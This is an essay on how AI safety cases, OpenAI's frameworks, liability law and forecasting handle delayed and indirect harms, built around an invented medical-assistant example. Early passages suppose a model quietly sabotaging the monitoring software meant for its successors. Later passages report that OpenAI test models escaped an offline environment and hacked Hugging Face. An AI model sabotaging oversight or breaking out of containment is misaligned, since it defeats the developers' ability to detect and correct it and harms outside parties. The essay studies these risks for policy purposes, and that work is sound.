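OpenAI also lists Research Categories, which are capabilities that don't yet meet the five criteria. Some need better tests. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. One category, "Undermining Safeguards", covers a model's ability and inclination to act against the protections placed on it, including by sabotaging them over time.

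Sabotage of this kind can produce a delayed harm within a single company. Suppose a model in internal use helps engineers maintain the software that will monitor its successors, and leaves that software less reliable than it looks. The first model might hurt no one before the developer retires it, and its safety case would appear correct. The harm occurs when a more capable successor misbehaves and the monitoring software fails to detect it. The first model's safety case would cover this risk only if the developer listed damage to future safeguards as an unacceptable outcome.

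If testers find that a model has some ability to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI proposes requiring that the argument for those safeguards hold up despite that ability. This requirement applies only if the model has High or Critical capabilities in a tracked category. But a weaker model could still do lasting damage if it worked on a stronger model's safeguards, so whether the requirement applies should depend partly on what the model works on.

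### Why persuasion came off the list

OpenAI's previous framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version removed it. Harm from persuasion would usually be gradual, as when many conversations shift people's political beliefs. OpenAI says it removed persuasion because the risks don't fit its criteria, though it doesn't specify which one they fail, and because many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It still forbids using its products to manipulate political views, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect people's emotional well-being.

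In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but thinks OpenAI remains responsible for its part. He points to the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action. A model with that ability would be alarming however society responded.

His objection seems right but incomplete, because a company can partly cause a harm that needs a social remedy. Antibiotic resistance also needs action from governments, hospitals and farmers, but it would be odd to conclude that a company whose product adds to the problem doesn't need to measure its contribution.

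The best reply on OpenAI's behalf appeals to what its leaders call resilience. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, comparing AI with cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without stopping people from driving. The comparison works well for harms that people can see and count, such as road deaths. But if doctors slowly lose their skills while their results with AI remain excellent, nothing may prompt a new law until late. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people will have lost some of their power to demand one.

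### The 2026 rewrite and safety cases for training

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, mentions both the recent evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and a recent attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. In July, OpenAI models under test had broken out of an environment meant to be offline and hacked into Hugging Face's systems.

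The changes OpenAI described responded to harm that happens fast. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that programs now sample a model's internal activity at every token (a small chunk of text). They aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying, and use roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, by Pachocki's account, it underestimated what the model could do. Such an alarm is well suited to a break-in, but it would have nothing to detect when an assistant recommends an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

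As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have replaced its 2025 framework. It was still using that framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical cybersecurity level. The fifth criterion therefore apparently still applies, and OpenAI has not indicated whether it will keep it in the rewrite.

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training runs cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI doubts that it can make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

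By November OpenAI was using safety cases and asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for more safety work. It now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. At each stage from research to external deployment, it checks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and level of access.

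This sequence is poorly suited to delayed harms. During training the medical assistant has no patients, so it would pass any review of whether it might escape or attack something. Its harm depends on mass use, which begins at the last stage. But the assistant acquires its prescribing habits during training, when the developer could correct them most easily. A developer that took the deaths seriously would put the prescribing test in the training case, years before any harm and before anyone relied on the product.

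Training cases are better suited to address damage that one model does to the next model's safeguards. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape its containment so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find. The safety of later models then depends partly on how thoroughly current models search. A training case that relied on such a search would need evidence that the models had really tried, and ideally a separate search by people or by a different company's model.

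### California's single-incident test

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework. It explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how OpenAI manages the most serious risks.

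OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. The term includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from developing, storing, using or deploying the company's most advanced models. One such risk is that a model "will materially contribute to" more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

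These thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework. Fifty deaths are a small fraction of "thousands", and $1 billion is less than a hundredth of "hundreds of billions". The prompt fault in the illustrative release, which kills 1,000 people, clears the legal number easily. (Whether wrong treatments in many hospitals over some months make up one incident is less clear, even though they come from the same fault.)

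The definition also suits long causal chains better than the one from Clymer and colleagues, which counts an outcome as a catastrophe only if the AI system was directly involved and the outcome would have been unlikely without it. A model can materially contribute to deaths that other people's choices helped to cause and, on an ordinary reading, to deaths that were likely anyway. The four companies with similar medical assistants could therefore no longer avoid the definition simply by citing one another's products.

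OpenAI's wording also sets no time limit. An incident in year 30 counts if the company could have foreseen it and its model contributed materially. The hospital failure therefore seems to qualify, since the system fails in many places at once and 10,000 people die.

The single-incident test is met only if one incident kills more than 50 people, regardless of the total across incidents. Two hundred incidents with 50 deaths each would kill 10,000 people, as many as the hospital failure, without meeting the test. Most deaths from resistant bacteria would be even more scattered, with one patient dying in one hospital and another a month later somewhere else.

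A lawyer could try to combine the scattered deaths by calling the release itself the incident, but that would be a very broad reading of the word. If twenty years of ordinary use were one incident, almost any total would count and the word "single" would add nothing. An outbreak that killed 60 patients in one hospital would more naturally count as a single incident, although someone would have to trace that strain back to the assistant.

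OpenAI's definition leaves room for cumulative harm, since it says systemic risk includes single incidents but does not limit it to them. In practice, however, OpenAI applies the definition to four kinds of risk, none of which covers the antibiotic deaths: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the sources it lists are things like misalignment, deception and self-improvement in the model. Those sources don't include doctors forgetting how to work without a diagnosis system. Hospitals that can no longer manage without one for that reason might seem to fit the definition, even though the model may be working exactly as its makers intended.

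The inclusion of harmful manipulation is surprising, since OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that undermine democratic processes, so the document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations does include a harm that is often slow and spread across many people. However, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three kinds of risk. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after deployment will often work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of a propaganda campaign that investigators can spot and shut down, but this approach leaves whoever decides on release without an estimate of manipulation risk to compare with the others.

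One requirement in the governance framework could help with delayed harms. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records why, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". At release, the hospital company could record that its justification fails once medical schools stop teaching unaided diagnosis, or once doctors' accuracy without the system falls by five points. Later reviewers would then know what to look for and have a reason to act long before year 30. This works only if somebody checks the conditions, including after the company has moved on to newer models.

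### Foreseeability in court

Developers may also be held liable for foreseeable harm under older, more general laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance that put public safety at risk and of breaking the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, the Los Angeles Times reports.

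These are allegations, and a court may reject them. They could be true even if Pachocki was right when he told reporters in August that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". OpenAI may have been unable to predict that its models would attack Hugging Face in particular, yet able to predict that some powerful model would eventually get out of a badly guarded test. Similarly, an assessor can foresee deaths from antibiotic resistance without knowing the bacterium, the hospital or the year.

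The suit is a poor guide to how a court would treat those deaths. The attack happened during the tests, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried it out, whereas a plaintiff in 2055 would have to show which company's assistant had bred the bacteria.

The definitions differ most clearly when one applies them to the same cases. The table uses three invented harms:

- Sudden: within a month of release, attackers use a model to shut down a power grid, and 5,000 people die in a week. No one could have done this with the tools of 2021.
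- Cumulative: the medical assistant's extra prescriptions lead to tens of thousands of scattered deaths over several decades.
- Delayed but irreversible: the dormant virus again, which infects thousands of people within a week of release and kills them ten years later, except that this time assessors could foresee the deaths and no treatment would be feasible.

| Test | Sudden | Cumulative | Delayed but irreversible |
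|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fifth criterion | Meets it: the harm is felt at once | Depends on what the assessor calls the outcome | Meets it: nobody can prevent the deaths after infection |
| All five of OpenAI's criteria | Meets them | Probably fails: no dangerous capability to test, and doubtfully "net new" | Meets them |
| Single-incident test, as OpenAI words it | Meets it | Fails, unless one outbreak kills more than 50 people | Meets it if the attack is the incident, since there is no time limit |
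| Clymer and colleagues' definition, with a one-year window | Meets it | Fails: the deaths come later, and the AI's "direct involvement" is disputable | The deaths fall outside the window, but the developer can list the infections |

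## Whether a developer should answer for delayed and indirect harm

A company could comply with every framework and statute that applies to it and still leave the antibiotic deaths out of its safety case. The argument that it ought to include them has three premises:

1. A safety case claims that releasing the system is acceptably safe.
2. A harm that the release would cause counts against that claim, whatever its date and whatever route it takes.
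3. Assessors can estimate some delayed harms well enough to affect the decision.

If all three premises are true, those harms belong in the safety case, though they don't necessarily rule out the release. The medical assistant helps nearly all of its patients, and a reviewer might decide that this benefit outweighs the deaths, but has to know about them first. Premise 3 depends on how far ahead anyone can forecast. The objections to the other two are matters of principle: a safety case can't cover everything, and a company isn't responsible for everything that follows from its actions.

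### How much a safety case should try to cover

A company can avoid premise 1 by making a narrower claim. It might argue only that, during its first year, the assistant is acceptably safe with respect to weapons, hacking and loss of control. The antibiotic deaths don't count against that claim. There is a good reason to narrow the claim, since a safety case that tries to cover every bad effect may cover none of them well.

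Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has widened. Safety engineers traditionally called a system safe if it posed no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment, and gave priority to direct, immediate and often physical harm. Researchers and governments now also apply the word to new kinds of harm from AI, such as bias in hiring software and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as low mood. Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether the change is good overall, but report complaints about it. John Tasioulas, who directed an AI ethics institute at Oxford, said that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this with asking the American workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination as well.

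The antibiotic deaths are a poor example of the problem, because only their delay and indirect cause are unusual. Death from infection is a familiar kind of harm to human health, and tens of thousands of deaths are a severe harm. The complaint applies better to relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose influence, because an evaluator would first have to decide whether that is a safety matter. A company could reasonably limit its safety case to severe harms of a familiar kind, which would preserve most of the rigour without excluding harms because they are delayed.

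Fearnley and Habli also see a benefit for safety cases when "safety" can mean many things, because developers have to specify which harms they have considered, why those harms matter, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. Readers can then see what the developer left out, though somebody still has to assess those omissions.

Safety engineers already deal with indirect harm in simpler systems. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) describes a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. It could cause harm indirectly if firefighters miss a fire, or if they respond to a false alarm and aren't available for a real fire. The engineers therefore require it to detect 95% of the active fires in its images and to raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Any death would also depend on dispatchers,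 fire crews and the weather, but the satellite's error rate affects how likely a death is.

Habli and colleagues propose "BIG" (balanced, integrated and grounded) safety cases, which address immediate and long-term hazards together. The top-level ethical argument is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Arguments about the whole system and the AI model come below it. The ethical argument includes the claim that no group bears the risk without sharing in the benefit. A developer would have trouble making this claim for the medical assistant, since today's patients get the small benefit of the extra antibiotics and many of the people who die in 2055 may get nothing. Because the ethical argument comes first, a reviewer would read about these future victims near the beginning. But Habli and colleagues concede that engineers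 have few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. Their detailed examples, such as the satellite and a robot that helps people dress, also have a much clearer purpose and setting than a general-purpose model.

If the scope has to be narrow, someone must decide what to leave out, and Feakins and colleagues ask who that should be. They illustrate the difficulty with a model trained towards a slightly wrong goal. That goal might count as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only once the developer could foresee a certain number of deaths.

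At present, developers mostly choose for themselves which harms to answer for. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), Maynard compares safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He infers four filters that determine which risks stay in a framework that a company writes for itself: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He calls the neglected risks "orphan risks". His main example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025 and brought back a year later under legal duties. He finds little evidence that the risk itself had suddenly grown in between.

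A company may have good reason to leave out a harm that it can't measure or that isn't severe. Competitive disadvantage is a bad reason, because it has no bearing on whether the release is safe. Maynard's documents show which risks the companies dropped, but they are weaker evidence of why. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks are deliberately limited to a few severe and irreversible risks, and that many developers also have broader risk policies. This is a fair defence if the broader policies can stop a release. Maynard notes that OpenAI published no thresholds for its remaining rules on persuasion and did not commit to a particular response.

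Premise 1 therefore holds with a qualification. A company may write a narrow safety case, but it can't rely on that alone to show that the release is acceptably safe.

### When other people's choices come in between

Premise 2 concerns harm that "the release would cause". On one traditional view, another person's free choice breaks the causal chain, and the resulting harm is that person's doing. The antibiotic deaths would then be the responsibility of the patients who took unnecessary pills and the doctors who prescribed them.

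The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was compatible with this view. It defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Kasirzadeh objects that the word "directly" leaves out cases in which AI plays a pivotal but less obvious part. For instance, advanced models could start an arms race between countries that ends in conflict, or AI-generated false information could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions. She suggests building a system to simulate such causal chains, but warns that long-term prediction of indirect effects is enormously complex. Her warning is a reason to doubt premise 3 in some cases, but it doesn't justify excluding an indirect harm that an assessor can estimate.

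Companies don't apply the free-choice view consistently either. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon acts freely and knowingly, yet companies count the resulting deaths in their frameworks. Habli and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model can't cause this harm without someone who has hostile intentions and the resources to act on them. If intervening choices cancelled a developer's responsibility, companies could remove nearly everything about misuse from their frameworks.

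The patients' actions do much less than the terrorist's to break the causal chain from the developer to the harm. The patients are following the product's advice, most of them know little about resistance, and the people who die in 2055 had no say in any of it.

Other people's choices do matter when they would have led to the same harm without the release. If the assistant clearly tells a patient that he doesn't need antibiotics, and he buys them from a website as he had always intended, the assistant hasn't made his taking them any more likely, so there is no extra harm to count. A sensible test for the safety case is whether the release raises the probability of the harm, given how people are likely to behave. An assessor can apply this test without dividing up the blame. A government that starts a war deserves far more blame than a company whose model helped to start an arms race, but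 the assessor can still include the war in the estimate.

### Ten developers and one harm

Suppose ten companies release AI medical assistants that overprescribe antibiotics, each assistant accounts for a tenth of the extra prescriptions, and the resulting resistant bacteria kill 10,000 people over several decades. If each company reports that its marginal risk is negligible, can all ten reports be correct?

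Whether a developer should answer for delayed and indirect harm depends on how its causal role is measured. Under a but-for test, the developer's release caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Marginal risk quantifies the same comparison as the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. A release contributes to a harm if it was part of what produced the harm, even if the harm would have happened anyway. In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a precise test for contribution, under which a condition contributes to a result if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

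| Version of the case | Deaths if all ten release | Deaths if one withholds | Marginal harm each reports | Sum of the ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each assistant adds its own tenth | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Resistance spreads only if at least six companies release | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Users of a missing assistant all switch to its rivals | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant adds its own tenth, the companies are wrong, because each one causes 1,000 deaths. That harm looks small only relative to a much larger total. If doctors' own overprescribing kills a million people over the same period, 1,000 deaths are an increase of 0.1%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in those from shark attacks.

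If resistance needs six assistants to spread, or if users of a withheld assistant would all switch to another, each company can truthfully report that its own product added no deaths. Yet nobody would have died if all ten companies had withheld their products. Under the but-for test, no company caused the deaths, but under Wright's test all ten did, because any six assistants are enough for resistance to spread and each assistant is a necessary member of some group of six.

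In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and they are all clearly acting wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one on its own. On this view, the ten companies can't excuse themselves by each reporting zero harm.

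Deciding which set of acts matters is harder. Almost any act belongs to some harmful set if the set is large enough, so Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If it takes six assistants to cause resistance, any five of the ten companies could have prevented it by withholding. There are 252 such groups, and nothing distinguishes them. Holding all ten companies answerable seems more reasonable than holding none, but Parfit's rule doesn't settle this.

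A company that is certain the other nine will release could also object that withholding its own assistant would save nobody. This may be a good reason to release, but it isn't evidence that the assistant is safe, which is what the company must show in a safety case. The company should therefore report its contribution, a tenth of the prescriptions behind 10,000 deaths, alongside its marginal risk, so that the decision-maker can consider both.

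### Choosing a baseline

A company still needs a baseline, or it would take responsibility for resistance that doctors had caused without any AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method that first estimates the risk in a world without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert reviewers, and then estimates how much the models add. The researchers note that loss of control has no such baseline. Hospitals' dependence on an AI diagnosis system also seems to have none, so in the illustrative release all 200 expected deaths from that dependence would be deaths that would not occur in a world without AI.

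The baseline becomes more contentious when it includes other AI systems. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers' policies use the two inconsistently.

In theory, a post-AI baseline can account for all of the harm. Let *H*(*n*) be the expected harm once *n* assistants are in use. The *n*th release adds *H*(*n*) − *H*(*n* − 1), and the ten additions sum to the total harm, *H*(10) − *H*(0). If resistance requires six assistants and the companies release one at a time, the sixth release adds 10,000 deaths and the other nine add none.

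This works only if somebody adds up the increases in risk, including the small ones. Small increases compound if companies judge each one relative to the existing risk. For example, if companies all treat a 5% increase as negligible, and together make ten releases a year that each add 5%, the risk after five years is 1.05⁵⁰, or about eleven, times what it was. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth, and calls it a slippery slope to compare each open-weights release with the company's previous one.

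The sum also fails if companies include their rivals' future releases in the baseline, because every company can then claim to be the last to release. A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme example. Three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough that it doesn't. Whichever AI comes first decides the outcome. A developer working alone would create a 72% chance of disaster. The chance is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. All three could claim that figure, and their reports would together account for less than a tenth of the danger.

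### If a rival would release anyway

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' behaviour into account, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the references are slight. Amazon, for instance, mentions only "existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Anthropic and OpenAI justified considering competitors on the grounds that keeping their own safeguards strict may do little to reduce the total risk if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

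Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably tell whether a rival's model is as dangerous as their own and has weaker safeguards. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections without being sure that the model had reached the threshold for them. Rivals may also exaggerate their models' abilities and keep some safeguards secret, and both would make a company too ready to relax its own safeguards.

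Even with perfect information, the argument is weak for harms that grow with use. Williams and colleagues give bad health advice as an example, since more users mean more people harmed. In the ten-company case, withholding one assistant makes no difference only if all its users switch to a rival. If a fraction *r* of them switch, withholding prevents (1 − *r*) × 1,000 deaths, assuming each assistant's harm is proportional to its use. If *r* is 80%, that is 200 deaths. A company that expects its product to attract people who don't yet use any medical assistant can't also assume that *r* is 100%.

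Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. They acknowledge that biosecurity researchers occasionally reason this way about a virus that other laboratories already handle, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

Companies' expectations of one another can also be self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. All ten makers of medical assistants could release for this reason even if each would prefer that none did. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that companies have no shared baseline, so the total risk could rise undetected.

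### How liability law limits distant responsibility

Legal rules vary between countries, but they commonly limit liability when a harm was unforeseeable, when someone else's act intervened, or when too much time has passed.

Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm. In the *Wagon Mound* case, decided in 1961, oil leaked from a ship in Sydney harbour, caught fire and burned a wharf. The Privy Council held that the ship's charterers weren't liable in negligence for the fire, because they couldn't reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords allowed a claim by a boy burned in an explosion after workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. Burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was a surprise. The antibiotic deaths are closer to the boy's burns, since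 the company's analysts predicted deaths from resistance and only the details were unknown.

A third party's voluntary act often relieves a defendant of liability, but it may not if the defendant should have guarded against that act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders left unsupervised on an island took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords held that their officers could owe the damaged yacht's owners a duty of care, because such damage was a likely result of leaving the boys unsupervised. Similarly, a company that sells medical advice should expect patients to follow it.

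Courts have sometimes also divided liability for a harm among many producers. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered DES, a hormone that doctors had given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later and couldn't find out which manufacturer had made the pills. The court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. This is very similar to charging each of the ten companies for a tenth of the harm, but *Sindell* was unusual, and many courts elsewhere have declined to follow it.

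Time limits are a bigger obstacle for the victims in 2055. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. However, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if the injury emerged too slowly for the person to sue within ten.

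The longer, 25-year limit helps with only one of the two kinds of delay. Somebody infected soon after release by a virus that lies dormant for twelve years has a latent injury, because the long delay is between the event and the harm. A patient who catches a resistant infection in 2055 falls ill within days, so the injury isn't latent, and the delay is between the release and the infection. For an assistant placed on the market in 2027, the ordinary limit would expire in 2037, and even the 25-year limit would expire in 2052. If the company substantially modifies a product, the period restarts for the modified version. This could help patients whose hospital relies on a recently modified diagnosis system, but it wouldn't help them claim for the decades in which earlier versions eroded doctors' skills.

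Time limits on legal claims exist because evidence disappears, companies close, and insurers need to know when their exposure ends. These reasons don't imply that late deaths matter less, and they have little force before a release, when the developer still exists and can change the product. If anything, the limits make an assessment before release more important, because a company that considered only its likely legal costs would ignore any death that came too late for a claim.

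### Three ways to assess delayed harm

Someone still has to assess delayed harms. The developer could include them in its safety case or commission a separate assessment of the effects on society, or a public body could assess all developers' products together.

If the safety case includes the estimate, the people who can stop the release will see it. The developer can also run the prescribing tests and retrain the assistant if it does badly. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers record the risk that remains after all their precautions, and how a named "risk owner" must either accept it or spend more on reducing it. For the medical assistant, a particular person would have to accept the expected deaths in writing. But a developer has commercial reasons to keep the estimate low, and it rarely has the epidemiologists to produce a good one. It also can't see how its rivals' assistants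 prescribe, so it has to guess at the total.

A separate assessment of delayed and indirect harms could use the right experts and standards of evidence, while the safety case stayed short enough for reviewers to check. This approach would also suit harms such as disempowerment, where people disagree about what to measure. But nobody would have to act on the assessment. A company could publish a thorough study of antibiotic resistance a year after millions of people started using its assistant. To prevent this, the company could require the study before release and make the decision-maker respond to it in writing. Courts reviewing environmental permits have had to decide how far a similar duty extends.

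Neither arrangement deals with the ten companies, since each could assess its own assistant honestly and still find a marginal risk of zero. A public body could examine all ten assistants together, estimate the total risk and set a limit on it. For example, it could license only five assistants if resistance spreads only once six are in use, which would prevent every death. Aviation offers a precedent. Ziosi and colleagues note that the American regulator, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

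Such a body would need access to prescribing data from every company and the legal power to refuse a release. Bacteria cross borders, so a national regulator would control only part of the problem. It couldn't recall a model whose weights were already public, and it would have to compare very different harms. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for combining frontier AI risks into a single judgement are underdeveloped, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable.

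For antibiotic resistance, it is probably best to divide the work between a public body and the companies. The public body would forecast resistance, decide how many extra prescriptions all the AI assistants together may cause, and give each company an allowance. Each company's safety case would have to show that its assistant stays within that allowance. The company could test this before release and check it again in the first year, without having to predict resistance in 2055.

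## How far ahead harms can be forecast

A public body could take over the job of predicting antibiotic resistance in 2055 from the company, but someone would still have to do it. Premise 3 is that assessors can estimate some delayed harms well enough to affect a release decision. The estimates don't need to be very precise. For the hospital diagnosis system, the difference between a 2% and a 3% chance of route B, the thirty-year route to 10,000 deaths, should not change the decision, but the difference between 2% and one in a million could well change it.

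### Multiplying five estimates

The analysts estimate the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, then multiply the five estimates to get 2%: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the illustrative release. The last column of the table replaces one estimate with 100% and keeps the other four.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Route B's chance if this step were certain |
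|---|---|---|
| 1. Hospitals rely on the system for most diagnoses | 80% | 2.5% |
| 2. Medical schools stop teaching unaided diagnosis | 50% | 4% |
| 3. Doctors who learned the older way retire by year 30 | 50% | 4% |
| 4. The system fails in many hospitals at once | 40% | 5% |
| 5. Hospitals can't repair or replace it in time | 25% | 8% |

Small errors compound quickly in a calculation like this. If every step is a quarter more likely than the analysts think, the first becomes certain, the last rises to about 31%, and the probability of the whole chain is 6.1%. If every step is a fifth less likely, it is 0.66%, about a ninth as much. Errors of about this size are hard to avoid, because few people could say with confidence whether medical schools have a 50% or a 40% chance of changing their teaching.

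That range assumes all five estimates are wrong in the same direction. If each were independently as likely to be too high as too low, this would happen only one time in sixteen, and a typical result would lie between about 1.2% and 3.3%. But the same analysts made all five estimates, and people who are too relaxed about hospitals' dependence on AI are probably too relaxed about medical schools as well.

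Even a ninefold range may not change the decision. At 0.66%, route B still causes 66 expected deaths, compared with one from the prompt fault, and its probability is more than six times Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1%. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0.008% to 75%, and reviewers would learn almost nothing from it.

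### Why a single chain can mislead

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump an even chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method didn't account for how surviving the early stages should raise a candidate's chances in the later ones, since he is probably stronger than people thought.

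The analysts could make the same mistake with the last two steps of route B. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one supplier comes to dominate the market. If it does, a fault will reach most hospitals and few of them will have another product to switch to, so step 4 has a 70% chance and step 5 a 45% chance. If it doesn't, the chances are 10% and 5%. The averages are still 40% and 25%, but the chance of both steps is 16%, not the 10% that comes from multiplying the averages. The probability of route B rises to 3.2%. The analysts would need to put 40% in the last row instead of 25%, because a mass failure makes it more likely that one supplier dominates.

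Dependence between the steps can also lower the chance that all five happen. For example, a government alarmed by what medical schools were doing might make hospitals keep a backup. If the analysts had estimated each step in isolation, the chance of all five could in principle be anything from zero to 25%, which is the chance of the least likely step.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same harm. A cyberattack could disable the diagnosis system, its maker could go bankrupt, or students could take classes on unaided diagnosis but never practise it. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a 9.6% chance that at least one occurs. An assessor who has worked out one route has at best found a minimum for the probability of the harm.

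Detail can also make a chain of events seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, since every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. The detail about retiring doctors may make Route B more persuasive in the same way. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps partly corrects for this, because it shows readers how unlikely the whole sequence is even when no single step sounds far-fetched.

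### The record of long-range forecasts

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most arguments about whether anyone can forecast decades ahead rely on anecdotes, either predictions that came true or famous failures. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result.

In one small study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of border changes and secessions.

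The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that occurs scores 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with a rule that always predicted the actual frequency of such events. The rule was hard to beat because it used frequencies that nobody could have known in advance.

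| Forecast | Experts | Non-experts | Actual frequency as the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

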